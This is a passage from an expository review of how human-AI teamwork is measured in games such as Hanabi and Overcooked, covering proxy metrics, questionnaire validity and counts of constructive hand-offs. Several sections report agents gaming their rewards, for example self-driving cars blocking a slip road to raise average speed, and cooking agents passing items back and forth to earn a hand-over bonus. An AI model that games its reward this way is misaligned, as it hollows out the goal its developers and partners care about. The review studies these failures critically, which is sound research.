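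The researchers don't expect every measure to be useful outside Hanabi. On an assembly line, for instance, people might prefer a partner that reliably repeats one action, so rewarding varied actions would make the partner worse. They are more hopeful about combining the task score with a penalty for moves that look bad to people. Such a penalty could discourage some excellent moves, like the one the Go program AlphaGo made against Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a mistake at first but turned out to be crucial to its win. The researchers suggest an agent could instead explain such moves to its partner beforehand.

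More seriously, a measure that predicts existing agents' ratings may stop doing so once developers train agents to score well on it. RandomBot, for example, had the most varied actions and the lowest ratings of all the agents, so training for variety alone would push an agent towards random play. RandomBot also had the lowest rate of playing cards that its information showed wouldn't fit, because it usually lost before it had much information about its cards.

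Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied this problem in several simulations. In one, a few self-driving cars were supposed to shorten everyone's journey, and their reward was the average speed of traffic. With ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But the trained cars blocked a motorway slip road, which sped up traffic already on the motorway and left everyone else stuck. The penalty for travel time was about 25 times as large as with ordinary driving. When the researchers also penalised the cars for straying too far from ordinary driving, the travel-time penalty fell to about half its original size.

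They also proved a lower limit on how much the real goal improves when an agent trains on a proxy:

gain in goal ≥ (1/*r*) × [gain in proxy − *D*√(1 − *r*²)]

Here *r* is the correlation between the proxy and the goal under the original behaviour, *D* measures how far the agent has moved from that behaviour, and both gains are in standard deviations. The proxy can gain at most *D*. If *r* is 0.9, the formula guarantees an improvement in the goal once the proxy has made 44% of that maximum gain, but if *r* is 0.3, the proxy must make 95% of it. We can't put Siu's correlations straight into this formula, because they are across ratings of agents and *r* is across individual situations and actions. The formula still shows why a weak proxy needs much more caution.

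A proxy can also become less informative without doing any harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses a proxy that equals the goal plus an error. If both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, selecting for higher proxy scores keeps improving the goal, even though the proxy becomes almost useless for telling the top candidates apart. In another example, extreme errors are more common and the largest ones tend to occur when the goal is low, and the same selection drives the goal to its minimum. Nobody has shown which case is closer to the measures in Hanabi.

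Training agents on measures of interaction can work if those measures are tied to success at the task. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Overcooked agents rewarded for handing over items learned to pass them back and forth without making progress. The researchers instead rewarded actions that made a teammate more likely to take an important next step, alongside the ordinary game reward. They then trained the final agent to move towards patterns of teamwork that had earned high scores, and it outscored agents trained with existing methods.

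Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, trained agents on a stand-in for people's experience and then asked people to judge the result. They used *Honor of Kings*, a game between two teams of five, and surveyed players about their own goals, such as having more highlight moments or collecting more resources. Adding the player's success at these goals to the agent's reward caused problems, because the agent also got credit for what the player would have achieved anyway. The team therefore estimated how well the player would do with the original agent and rewarded the new agent only for improving on that.

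They tested the new agent with 30 experienced players, most of whom were satisfied with it and thought it made the game better. An agent trained on the Hanabi measures would need a similar test with new players, because the existing ratings are for agents that were not trained to do well on those measures.

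## What people's ratings of a teammate measure

The Hanabi researchers judged automatic measures by how well they predicted people's ratings. This makes sense only if the ratings are themselves a good measure of a teammate. A questionnaire score could also reflect a lucky game, a person's opinion of AI in general, or a generous mood.

### Reliability and validity

A questionnaire is reliable if its results are consistent. People who agree with one statement should tend to agree with others about the same quality, and the same person should answer similarly if asked again. A questionnaire is valid if its score tracks the quality it is named after.

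Researchers usually report how well the statements agree as a number called Cronbach's alpha. If a scale has *k* statements and the answers to any two of them have an average correlation of *r*, alpha is roughly

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Alpha rises with the number of statements in a scale as well as with how strongly the answers to them correlate. At an average correlation of 0.5, a scale of three statements has an alpha of 0.75 and a scale of fourteen has an alpha of 0.93.

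A scale can be very reliable without being very valid. Suppose 40% of the variation in a rating comes from how well the agent cooperates, 30% from whether the pair won, 20% from what each person thinks of AI and 10% from careless answers. Only carelessness makes a person's answers to the statements inconsistent, so alpha would be about 0.9. But if these influences are independent, the rating's correlation with cooperation is √0.4, or about 0.63. If people played again and the new result was unrelated to the first, their two ratings would correlate at about 0.6. Repeating the game would reveal the effect of winning, but not the effect of attitudes to AI, which would be the same both times.

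### Hoffman's fluency scale

Many questionnaires about robot and AI teammates borrow statements from a scale that Guy Hoffman published in 2019. The scale is meant to measure fluency, the smooth, well-timed coordination that people achieve when they are used to a task and to each other. Its eight statements include "the human-robot team worked fluently together", "the robot was untrustworthy" and "the robot was committed to the success of the team".

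In the HRI Scale Database's *Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), expert reviewers found that the scale met six of their 13 guidelines. Hoffman had defined fluency clearly and reported a reliability figure and a test of validity, but the reviewers judged that the scale's statements don't capture fluency as Hoffman defined it. Only two of the eight statements mention fluency, and none mentions timing. The reviewers also found no factor analysis, a method that groups statements by how people's answers vary together. Without one, it is hard to know whether the statements measure one quality or several.

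Hoffman also proposed four measures that need only a stopwatch. *Cyber-Physical Testbed for Human-Robot Collaborative Task Planning and Execution* (2019) defines them as shares of the total task time. Human idle time and robot idle time are the shares in which each partner does nothing. Concurrent activity is the share in which both are working. Functional delay is the time between the end of one partner's action and the start of the other's, and can be negative if the second action starts before the first ends.

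These measures partly depend on each other. Suppose that in a 100-second job the person is idle for 30 seconds and the robot for 40, including 5 seconds when both are idle. They are then active at the same time for 100 − 30 − 40 + 5 = 35 seconds, so concurrent activity is 35%. None of the measures shows whether the activity is useful. For example, an Overcooked agent that keeps picking up and putting down the same onion would be counted as active the whole time.

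Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions*, tested whether the timing measures are related to people's ratings of the statements. They filmed a person and a real robot doing a shared task, with three versions of the video for each kind of timing they varied. Between 49 and 53 online participants watched each set of three and rated every video on Hoffman's eight statements.

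Most of the ratings didn't change with the timing. The evidence favoured no effect in 33 of the 40 comparisons (eight statements for each of five sets of videos). The clearest effect was on the statement that the team worked fluently together. Agreement with it rose as concurrent activity rose from 28% to 49% of the task and the time both partners were idle fell from 5.1% to 3.3%. The data were about 18 times as probable if the video made a difference as if it didn't (a ratio known as a Bayes factor). Agreement with the statements about the robot's trustworthiness, intelligence, commitment and importance didn't change with the timing in any of the five sets.

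Only a few of the eight statements are sensitive to timing, so averaging all eight may hide its effect. However, the participants only watched videos, and someone who has to wait for a robot may notice a delay that a viewer doesn't. Some of the differences between videos were also small. The robot's idle time, for instance, varied only from 44% to 53%.

### Two scales for cooperation with AI

The Hanabi study in which 94 people rated a rule-based agent well above a learned one was part of a project to develop two questionnaires. Attig and colleagues tested them in three studies with 409 people in total.

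People use the Perceived Cooperativity Scale to rate a partner's behaviour during one task. It is based on joint activity theory, which lists eight characteristics of a good partner in work where each side depends on the other. Such a partner makes its intentions clear, lets others follow its progress, communicates well, knows its limits, behaves reliably, accepts direction, concentrates on what matters and coordinates its work with theirs. The researchers turned this list into 15 statements in everyday language. Each begins "I had the feeling that" and ends with a description such as "the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve" or "the agent was able to react to external guidance".

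The Teaming Perception Scale is about whether the person felt part of a team. It draws on evolutionary theory, in which cooperating means giving something up to benefit someone else, so it covers both sides' contributions. Three of its nine statements are about the team ("The agent and I supported each other"), three about the person ("I supported the agent") and three about the partner ("The agent contributed to achieving the common goal"). People answer both scales from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree). Both also have a version for human partners that changes only the word for the partner.

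In the Hanabi study, students played two games with another person, two with the rule-based agent and two with the learned one, and filled in both scales after each pair of games. They also rated their confidence in each answer. The researchers dropped the statement on the cooperativity scale about whether the agent could realise that the two players had different approaches, because students were unsure how to answer it and their answers didn't fit well with the rest.

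In the second study, 182 people checked encyclopaedia articles for errors with four versions of a chatbot. One version helped, one also supplied sources, one simplified the text without being asked, and one failed to help. In the third study, 133 electric car drivers rated Tesla's trip planner only on the cooperativity scale, because the researchers didn't think a route planner had enough agency to seem like a teammate.

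The table shows alpha averaged over all the studies that used each scale, and the mean ratings in Hanabi.

| Scale | Alpha | Another person | Rule-based agent | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity | 0.93 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Teaming: the team | 0.91 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Teaming: one's own part | 0.55 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| Teaming: the partner's part | 0.77 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |

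Attig and colleagues predicted that people would rate the human partner highest and the learned agent lowest, and on the cooperativity scale they did. The rule-based agent scored far above the learned agent (d = 1.22, where 0.8 is conventionally large) but only slightly below the human partner (d = 0.23). On the teaming scale as a whole, ratings of the rule-based agent and the human partner didn't differ significantly.

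People rated their own contribution about the same whoever they played with. The researchers suspect that this is partly because people see themselves in a flattering light, although players in Hanabi also have little choice about how much to cooperate. Including these answers in an overall teaming score hides some of the difference between partners. The two agents are 1.6 points apart on the team statements but only 1.0 apart on the combined score. The researchers recommend reporting the three parts separately.

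### How much the new scales prove

The scales can clearly tell a partner people like from one they don't. It is less clear that they measure cooperation and not general approval. Ratings on the cooperativity scale correlated at 0.74 on average with ratings of the partner's competence. In the games with the rule-based agent, they correlated at 0.83 with the team statements, even though the researchers meant these to measure something different. Since neither scale is perfectly reliable, the underlying qualities must be even more closely related:

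0.83 / √(0.94 × 0.88) ≈ 0.91

Here 0.94 and 0.88 are the alphas of the two scales in those games. So in Hanabi, the two questionnaires measured nearly the same thing. The correlation was lower with the chatbots, between 0.63 and 0.73, so the questionnaires may be easier to tell apart in other tasks. People filled in all the questionnaires in one sitting, which can inflate such correlations, as Attig and colleagues acknowledge.

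The trip planner results raise a similar doubt. Alpha was 0.91, although some of the statements are odd for a route planner, such as one about whether it tried to solve problems that arose during "our cooperation". The researchers take the result as a sign that the scale still works for simple tools. But alpha would also be high if drivers who liked the planner gave it high marks on every statement.

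The comparison of partners doesn't show what the ratings measure either, because the learned agent had trained only with the rule-based agent and probably played poorly with anyone else. People may have given it low ratings because they lost. To find out, the researchers would need to compare ratings with game scores, which they left to future work. They also suggest checking whether people who rate the agent higher follow its suggestions more often, or say "we" when they describe the game.

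A good test would compare partners with equal scores, since the earlier Hanabi experiment found that people can still strongly prefer one of them. If the cooperativity scale predicted which partner people chose to play with again, it would be measuring something that the score doesn't.

### Considerate agents and greedy ones

In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025) studied what people prefer by changing an agent's behaviour one rule at a time. In their game, a person and an agent each steer a marker around a circular area and catch moving targets worth up to 15 points. A target disappears when either partner catches it. The screen shows the team's score and each partner's individual score.

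All five agents used the same program to plan up to three catches ahead. The Ignorant agent took no notice of the person. The Omit agent ignored any target that the person was heading for or would catch on the way. The other three also ignored those targets, and each had one extra rule. The Divide agent stayed in the half of the area away from the person, the Delay agent paused before each new target for about as long as the person did, and the Bottom-Feeder went for the least valuable targets.

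The researchers analysed the results of 287 people. Each played a three-minute round with two of the agents, rated both on eight statements and chose the one they preferred. They then repeated this with the same two agents and a different number of targets. The agents had new names and colours the second time so that people wouldn't recognise them. The table shows how often people chose each agent over the other one they played with.

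| Agent | Up to 5 targets at once | Up to 15 targets at once |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | 67% | 44% |

The most informative comparison is between Ignorant and Omit, since they differ only in whether the agent leaves the person's targets alone. Of the people who met both, 82% preferred Omit when targets were scarce and 71% did when there were more. Yet the team scores were close, because the person mostly gained what the agent gave up. Ignorant's score was slightly higher with few targets and Omit's was slightly higher with many, though the latter difference wasn't significant.

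Mayer and colleagues then fitted a model of people's choices. Each agent has a utility *U*, a weighted sum of its measured features, and the difference between two utilities gives the odds of choosing one over the other:

log [ *P*(choose *X*) / *P*(choose *Y*) ] = *U*(*X*) − *U*(*Y*)

People preferred agents whose score was closer to their own, with moderate evidence when targets were scarce (a Bayes factor of 7) and very strong evidence when there were many (272). Neither the person's score nor the agent's had a noticeable effect on the choice by itself. People seemed to mind falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it. When targets were scarce, they also avoided agents that often took a target the person had already picked.

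The researchers conclude that people want to make a meaningful contribution. This fits the data, but the experiment didn't vary contribution on its own. The Delay agent slowed down to narrow the gap in scores, yet people chose it only about half the time. There was also no good evidence that answers to "I contributed more to the team's performance", one of the eight statements, influenced the choice once the other ratings were in the model. The display may matter too, because people who can't see separate scores have less reason to compare them.

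Ratings predicted 84% of choices with few targets and 81% with many, while the objective measures predicted 62% in both cases (guessing would get about 50%). This doesn't show that ratings are a better measure of a teammate, because people gave them just before they chose, and one of the statements they rated was that the bot was fun to play with. Someone who has just said that one bot was more fun will usually pick it. A harder test would be whether the ratings predict which bot the same people choose a week later.

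### A partner whose behaviour people can direct

In Overcooked, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, tested whether people like an agent more when they can tell it what to do. They trained one agent to play in many different styles. On top of the ordinary reward, it received a bonus each time it did a particular job itself:

training reward = game reward + Σ *w*ᵢ *e*ᵢ

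Here *e*ᵢ is 1 when the agent does job *i*, such as delivering a soup, putting an onion in a pot or filling a dish. The weight *w*ᵢ changed at random from game to game, and the agent could see it. After training, a person can set a weight to 1 to encourage a job, −1 to discourage it or 0 to leave it to the agent.

They first hid the controls, set every weight to 0 and compared the agent with an ordinary self-play agent. Fifty-nine people each made ten comparisons, two in each of Carroll's five kitchens. With nothing else to distinguish the agents, preference followed the score. The new agent scored significantly higher in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, and most people preferred it only in those four.

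The second experiment had 116 new participants, who earned a bonus for every dish the pair delivered. Each played ten rounds in each of two kitchens. They chose the agent's settings in three rounds, could see but not change them in three, and had them hidden in three. They then picked which kind of partner to have for the last round. After every round, they rated the partner on a slider, which the researchers divided into 21 steps.

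The table shows how many steps higher people rated the partner than a partner with hidden settings, after adjusting for the number of dishes delivered, the kitchen and the settings themselves. The last row shows the effect of delivering one more dish on the rating.

| | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings visible but fixed | 1.76 | 0.39 (not significant) | 0.18 (not significant) |
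| Settings chosen by the person | 2.09 | 1.55 | 1.39 |
| One more dish delivered | 0.90 | 1.25 | 1.23 |

Most of the gain in predictability came from seeing the settings. Being able to choose them made the partner only a little more predictable, but it raised the ratings for effectiveness and enjoyment by more than a full step. Overall, people valued control slightly more than one extra dish. The researchers' model predicted that, in every kitchen, most people would pick the controllable partner for the last round.

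People therefore called a partner more effective when they controlled it, even after the analysis had adjusted for how much the pair delivered. If "effective" means producing more soup, the rating is partly wrong. The partner may also have been better in a way the score didn't show. Someone who plans to do all the deliveries will find an agent easier to work with if it leaves the dishes alone, and people with control could set it to do that. The fixed settings were random, so they often wouldn't have suited the person's plan. Giving people the settings they had asked for earlier, without letting them choose again, would show how much of the effect comes from a better match.

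In three of the kitchens, people tended to encourage one job and discourage the other even though different settings would have scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez think people gave up points to make the agent more predictable. But people had only a few rounds to find out which settings scored best, so some may not have known.

### When scores and ratings agree

The more considerate agents lowered the team's score only slightly, and in McDonald and Gonzalez's first experiment the better-scoring partner was usually the more popular one. *Beyond Partner Diversity*, a 2026 study of team steering, gives similar evidence. In it, 30 people tested IBTS, the Overcooked agent that had learned to steer towards high-scoring teamwork, against MEP and GAMMA, two learned agents that had trained with varied partners. Ten people played one-on-one with the agents, and the other 20 played in pairs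 with an agent as the third cook.

There were three kitchens for each team size. In two of the six combinations, IBTS scored significantly higher than both of the other agents.

| Kitchen and team | IBTS | MEP | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, one person | 251.4 | 217.0 | 173.7 |
| Forced Coordination, two people | 479.1 | 435.1 | 423.0 |

The participants also rated each agent on a five-point scale for fluency, trust, satisfaction and how evenly the work was divided. Some of the fluency statements were adapted from Hoffman's. Participants generally rated IBTS at least as favourably as the other two agents. In the three-player games, however, they trusted all the agents less than they trusted the other person.

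This is weak evidence that scores and ratings are correlated. The researchers show the ratings in a chart but report no statistical tests, so small differences between the agents could be due to chance. People also filled in only one questionnaire for each agent, after playing all three kitchens in a fixed order. The last was Asymmetric Advantages, where IBTS had no significant lead. If people mainly remembered the last game, their ratings barely reflect the games in which IBTS did best.

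The game also waited for every player to choose an action before it moved on. This was fair to the human players, who can't react as fast as a program, but it removed most of the real-time waiting and rushing that fluency is supposed to be about. Fluency ratings in this game may reflect sensible choices more than good timing.

### What else gets into a rating

Even a good questionnaire will partly measure what happened in the game. In the Overcooked experiment on control, each extra dish raised the ratings by about one step on the 21-step slider. This is reasonable if the partner helped to deliver the dish, but misleading if the person did it alone or the round was easy. Hanabi would be convenient for separating the partner's contribution from luck, because researchers could give people the same agent with either a favourable or an unfavourable order of cards. Any difference in the ratings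 would then have to come from the deal and its consequences.

People's expectations of AI may also affect their ratings. After participants had played, but before they rated their partner, Attig and colleagues told them whether the partner had been human. This could have affected the gap of 0.4 points between the human partner and the rule-based agent on the cooperativity scale. It can't easily explain the much larger gap between the two agents, since people knew that both were artificial. Telling some people that a human partner was a program, or the reverse, would show how much the label matters.

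The order in which people meet their partners can also change their answers. Mayer and colleagues modelled this with an order term, which was close to zero when there were few targets. With many targets, it was 1.07 in the model that used ratings, so someone who rated two agents identically had about a 75% chance of choosing the one they had met first. The researchers balanced the order across participants, so this shouldn't have favoured any particular agent. But if a study always presented its new agent first, such an effect could be mistaken for a real preference.

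None of these studies covers more than a few games or tasks with each partner, so they can't show how ratings change over months of use. People can also be wrong about what a partner did for them, including how much time it saved.

### Enjoyment and control

Whether control is part of being a good teammate depends on how one defines a good teammate. In joint activity theory it is, because a good partner accepts direction, and the cooperativity scale has a statement about whether the person could influence how the agent proceeded. A practical argument for including control is that an agent someone can redirect is safer to rely on than one they can't, even if both score the same today, because the person can correct it when something goes wrong.

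A developer could raise an agent's ratings by adding a settings panel without improving its ability to cooperate. But people seem to care whether the controls work. McDonald and Gonzalez found that participants rated partners higher when they thought the partner had followed its settings, and this mattered more when they had chosen the settings themselves. So a panel that did nothing would probably not please people for long.

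Enjoyment is harder to count as part of cooperation, and neither of the new scales has a statement about it. In a game that people play for fun, enjoyment is much of the purpose. At work, it may affect whether people keep using an agent, but they can enjoy working with an agent that does its share badly. It is better to report enjoyment separately than to add it to a teamwork rating, where a high score for fun could offset a low one for reliability.

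People's responses to the Bottom-Feeder agent suggest that they don't simply reward an agent for making them look good. It left the valuable targets to the person and was the most popular agent when targets were scarce. When targets were plentiful, chasing the least valuable ones wasted time. People then chose it less than half the time and rated it less competent than any other agent, including the one that ignored them.

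## High team reward with little cooperation in Overcooked

A rating records what a person noticed and felt about a partner. Researchers can also count from a recording of a game how often one partner's work helped the other. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) did this for Overcooked in *Who Is Helping Whom?*. They argue that team reward hides how the partners worked together, and that surveys of players give only limited insight into it.

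### Required and optional cooperation

Their argument depends on whether one player could do the job alone. Zhang and Kambhampati (2014), in *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning*, define a task as requiring cooperation if a team can complete it but no single member can. For example, if a parcel has to be flown to another city and delivered somewhere without an airport, the job needs both a plane and a truck. When one member would be enough, adding another only affects efficiency, such as how long the job takes.

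Not all Overcooked kitchens require cooperation. Forced Coordination does, because one cook has the onions and dishes and the other has the pots. But in Counter Circuit, one cook can make soup alone while the other stands still, so a team that scores 80 points there may not have worked together.

Biswas and colleagues also expect agents to learn little cooperation when it is optional. Suppose carrying an onion to the pot is worth 6 points to the team, while leaving it on the counter is worth 10 if the partner collects it and nothing otherwise. Early in training, the partner acts almost at random. If it collects 30% of the onions, leaving one on the counter is worth only 3 points on average, so the agent learns to carry them all. The partner then gets no practice at collecting onions, and the pair never finds the better plan, which researchers call the shadowed equilibrium problem.

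### Constructive interdependence

To count useful help, the team describes each game in STRIPS, a notation for planning problems from 1971. Every action *a* has a set of facts that must be true before a player can do it, pre(*a*), and a set of facts that it makes true, add(*a*). An earlier action *b* by one player and a later action *a* by the other are interdependent if

add(*b*) ⊆ pre(*a*)

In other words, *b* creates a condition that *a* needs. The interdependence is constructive if, in addition, the object involved ends up serving the goal and the players don't merely pass it back and forth. The second condition means that the giver never gets the object back in the same state, and the receiver hadn't already held it in that state.

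For example, a person in Counter Circuit puts an onion on the middle counter. A few steps later the agent picks it up, which it can only do because the person put it there. The agent drops the onion into a pot, the soup cooks and one of them serves it. This counts as one constructive interdependence. It wouldn't count if nobody served the soup, or if the agent put the onion back and the person picked it up again.

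The rule against passing things back can exclude real help. In a search-and-rescue example, a nurse hands a medical kit to a colleague to free both hands, then takes it back to treat a victim. The kit comes back in the same state, so the exchange fails the check. Biswas and colleagues solve this by labelling the kit as "passed temporarily", which changes its state. But someone has to think of such cases and write them in for each new task.

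### The agents and their partners

The researchers tested four agents, called COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP. FCP comes from Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind, and COLE from *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023). All four methods first create a varied group of partners through self-play, then train one agent to earn a high reward with them. They differ in how they make the group varied.

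Each agent played with copies of itself, with a human model and with people, in both Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. In Counter Circuit, it also played with a scripted partner that kept putting onions on the middle counter for the agent to collect.

The team recruited 36 university students. Five of them took part in a pilot, which left 31 for the final study. The paper gives the participants' experience only for all 36, of whom 23 didn't know the game. Each person played a trial round and then 16 one-minute rounds with different trained partners, and answered six questions after each round. (The paper is inconsistent about the goal. The main text says that the team had to deliver three soups and the appendix says one, but the best human teams scored 120, which is six soups at the usual 20 points each.)

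### Results without people

With the scripted partner, COLE averaged 36 points and MEP 43. COLE left 89% of the partner's openings unused, and MEP left 76%. An opening is an action the other player could build on, such as putting an onion on the counter. COLE averaged 0.60 constructive interdependences and MEP 0.83, compared with the 4.4 and 6.6 that the researchers calculated for pairs in which both partners follow the plan.

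HSP and FCP used none of the openings and scored 0. Reward was enough to show that these two did not cooperate, because the scripted partner never made soup. Team reward can hide an agent's lack of cooperation only if its partner can do the missing work.

The self-play results are better evidence that teams with the same reward can cooperate to different degrees. In Counter Circuit, COLE and HSP both scored 120 when paired with copies of themselves, but COLE's pairs averaged 10.2 constructive interdependences and HSP's averaged 1.8. When paired with the human model, HSP scored 160 with 4.5 constructive interdependences, and COLE scored 100 with 7.5.

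The paper's text doesn't always match its tables, and the figures here come from the tables. The text lists 1.83 constructive interdependences for MEP with the scripted partner, but the table lists 0.83. The text also names MEP as the top scorer with the human model in Counter Circuit, although HSP scored more. It states that unproductive interdependences always outnumbered constructive ones when agents played Counter Circuit with copies of themselves, but COLE had more constructive ones. The self-play and human-model tables list the same two counts of constructive interdependences for MEP (1.05 and 29.5), so one pair may be a copying mistake.

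### Results with people

The next table shows the averages for games with people. Cooperation is optional in Counter Circuit and required in Forced Coordination. The last column in each half is the share of the person's openings that the agent didn't use.

| Agent | Optional: reward | Constructive | Unused | Required: reward | Constructive | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.89 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.37 | 38% |
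| MEP | 50.0 | 0.92 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.69 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.38 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.05 | 41% |
| FCP | 22.6 | 0.97 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.06 | 37% |

Reward and constructive interdependence correlated at 0.81 where cooperation was required and at 0.19 where it was optional. Biswas and colleagues conclude that reward is a reliable proxy for cooperation only where cooperation is required.

The correlation is high mostly because of the kitchen's layout. In Forced Coordination, three onions and a dish have to cross the counter for each soup, so a 20-point soup should take four hand-offs. COLE's teams averaged 56.87 points, or 2.84 soups, which should take 11.4 hand-offs and matches the average in the table. The calculation is also right to within 2% for the other three agents. A developer can therefore learn almost nothing from the average count in this kitchen that isn't already clear from the reward.

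The low correlation is also less striking than it looks, because people and agents averaged only one or two constructive interdependences per game in Counter Circuit. Chance has a large effect on a count that small, so the count would be unlikely to correlate strongly with anything. COLE, the agent with the highest reward, also had the highest count, so a developer choosing between these four agents would have picked the same one by either measure.

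The partners passed few items to each other when they didn't have to. Counter Circuit had between 0.4 and 0.9 constructive interdependences per soup, compared with about four in Forced Coordination.

The unused openings are harder to interpret. If a beginner in Counter Circuit puts an onion down to free their hands, that counts as an opening, whether or not they want the agent to take it. In Forced Coordination, the person with the onions has little reason to put one on the shared counter except to pass it. Part of the gap between the kitchens may therefore come from differences in what people intended. Biswas and colleagues note that some participants preferred to work alone. But the scripted partner followed a plan that depended on the agent collecting the onions, and the agents still ignored at least three quarters of its openings. This suggests the unused openings are mostly the agents'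 fault.

More recent agents may do better. In cross-play on the first layout of OvercookedV2, agents trained with FCP's method averaged 1 point, far fewer than the policies that GPT-6 Astra wrote. Chirra and colleagues found that policies written by language models take on complementary roles and form conventions with a partner during the game. But their main comparison is by reward, so it doesn't show how often such an agent would pick up an onion that a person had left for it.

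### People who make up for a weak partner

Biswas and colleagues warn that people may compensate for an agent that does little, so that the team still scores well, but their own measure can't detect this. Suppose three pairs each serve four soups in Counter Circuit.

| Pair | Team reward | Constructive interdependences | Soups served by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person does everything | 80 | 0 | 0 |
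| Each makes two soups alone | 80 | 0 | 2 |
| The person passes onions and dishes, the agent cooks and serves | 80 | 16 | 4 |

In the first pair, the person does all the work while the agent is idle, and in the second, they share the work equally, but both pairs have zero interdependences. Counting who served the soups distinguishes these two pairs, but it gives the agent in the last pair all the credit for a job that both did. This ambiguity arose in the actual self-play results, where FCP scored 60 in Counter Circuit with no interdependences of any kind. Those numbers don't show whether both copies cooked.

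A better way to find out whether a person is compensating is to see how well they do without help:

agent's contribution = *J*(π, *h*) − *J*(idle, *h*)

Here *J* is again a pair's expected score, *h* is the person, and "idle" is a partner that stands out of the way and does nothing. If someone scores 60 alone and 76 with the agent, the agent adds 16 points. If they score 90 alone, the agent lowers the score by 14. The paper reports no scores for people cooking alone. This omission matters most for FCP, whose human teams served barely more than one soup per game in Counter Circuit.

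The opposite can happen too, when a strong agent hides what the person is doing. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) had 23 people play 20 games each in Cramped Room with the same self-play agent. The team's score didn't change significantly over the 20 games, but people delivered a growing share of the soups. Pairs of people improved steadily. The researchers think people were learning in both cases, but the agent could do so much of the job alone that their learning made no difference to the score. People may also have taken over the deliveries because they wanted to contribute, as people did in Mayer's target-catching game. The researchers ran the experiment mainly to demonstrate their software.

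Extra effort doesn't always raise a team's score. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), people who piloted a craft through rings with an AI made significantly more control movements than people in all-human teams, although the AI acted about as often as a human teammate would. The teams with the AI also performed worse. The researchers suggest that people disrupted the team by trying to correct what they saw as the AI's faults. But poor performance may also have led people to make more corrections.

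### Working apart and giving way

Passing fewer items isn't necessarily worse cooperation. In the earlier example, where carrying an onion is worth 6 points and a successful hand-off 10, leaving the onion on the counter scores more on average only if the partner collects it more than 60% of the time. The agents in the study ignored at least 70% of people's openings in Counter Circuit, so it was sensible for people to carry their own onions.

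With a capable partner, however, passing onions is the only way to get a perfect score in Counter Circuit, as *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) explains, so this kitchen is a fair place to look for missed cooperation. If each cook had their own onions, pot and serving counter, the best pair might never pass anything.

The measure also doesn't count giving way to a partner, because Biswas and colleagues track what players pick up and put down in Overcooked, but not how they move. Stepping aside for a partner carrying soup, as in one of Knott and colleagues' unit tests, would not increase the count. Yet moving well is a large part of cooperating in a small kitchen. According to *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), the best way to work with a skilled cook in a cramped kitchen is to plate and deliver the soup, enter the cook's path only to plate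 it, and leave immediately.

In comments collected for *CooT* (2025), several players complained that their agent partner blocked their path, and one wrote that it "wouldn't back down". Another player praised a fast partner but admitted to not taking advantage when it put things on the middle island. So people also miss chances to cooperate, but Biswas and colleagues report only the chances that agents missed.

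The notation could represent giving way if someone added a fact such as "the path is clear". The search-and-rescue example already counts a firefighter who puts out a fire so that a nurse can treat a victim faster. In Overcooked, counting collisions may be simpler. In a 40-person study in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, the agent with the fewest collisions per delivery also got the highest ratings for fluency. But it also had the highest score in all five kitchens, so people may have been responding to the score as much as to the smooth movement.

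Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoBench*, avoid relying on one measure of cooperation. They tested teams of language-model agents on 897 simulated household tasks and scored four skills separately: dividing the work, doing things in the right order, sharing a tool and handing things over. The hand-over score is

*C* = 1 − min(1, (*o* + *w*)/*h*)

where *h* is the number of successful hand-overs, *o* is how often the giver overfills the shared surface and *w* is how often the receiver waits at an empty one. A team with ten hand-overs, one overflow and two waits scores 0.7. Unlike a simple count, this score falls when the timing is bad.

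A model can be good at one of these skills and bad at another. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.91 for dividing work and 0.18 for handing over, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.63 and 0.99. Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between the four scores across GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts (from −0.10 to 0.16). This is weaker evidence because the model scored close to the maximum on three of the four skills, leaving little variation to correlate. The large differences between models are a better reason to think that counting hand-overs alone would miss a lot.

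### Rewarding agents for cooperation

In a preliminary experiment, Biswas and colleagues added their measure to the training reward:

training reward = task reward + 0.3 × constructive interdependence

They trained FCP, MEP and HSP for 5 million time steps with and without the addition. With it, constructive interdependence rose throughout training, while the task reward stayed about the same. Cooperation hardly increased without it.

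The result shows that agents can learn to pass things without losing points. But the task reward didn't go up, as it should have if the extra hand-offs had made the pairs faster. The agents may have learned hand-offs that were harmless but useless. For example, an agent could put every onion down beside the pot for its partner to drop in, which would pass both checks but save no time. The rule against passing things back does at least block the cruder trick that agents learned in *Beyond Partner Diversity*. The paper doesn't report how well people worked with the retrained agents, which would be the best test of whether the extra hand-offs help.

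### Were the surveys uninformative?

After rounds in Counter Circuit, people rated the statement "My partner responded to my attempts to work with them" 3.33 out of 5 on average, and "My partner attempted to work with me" 3.31. Both are slightly but significantly above the neutral 3. Since the agents had ignored most of the openings people gave them to cooperate, Biswas and colleagues take these ratings as a sign that people's impressions are a poor guide to whether a team cooperated.

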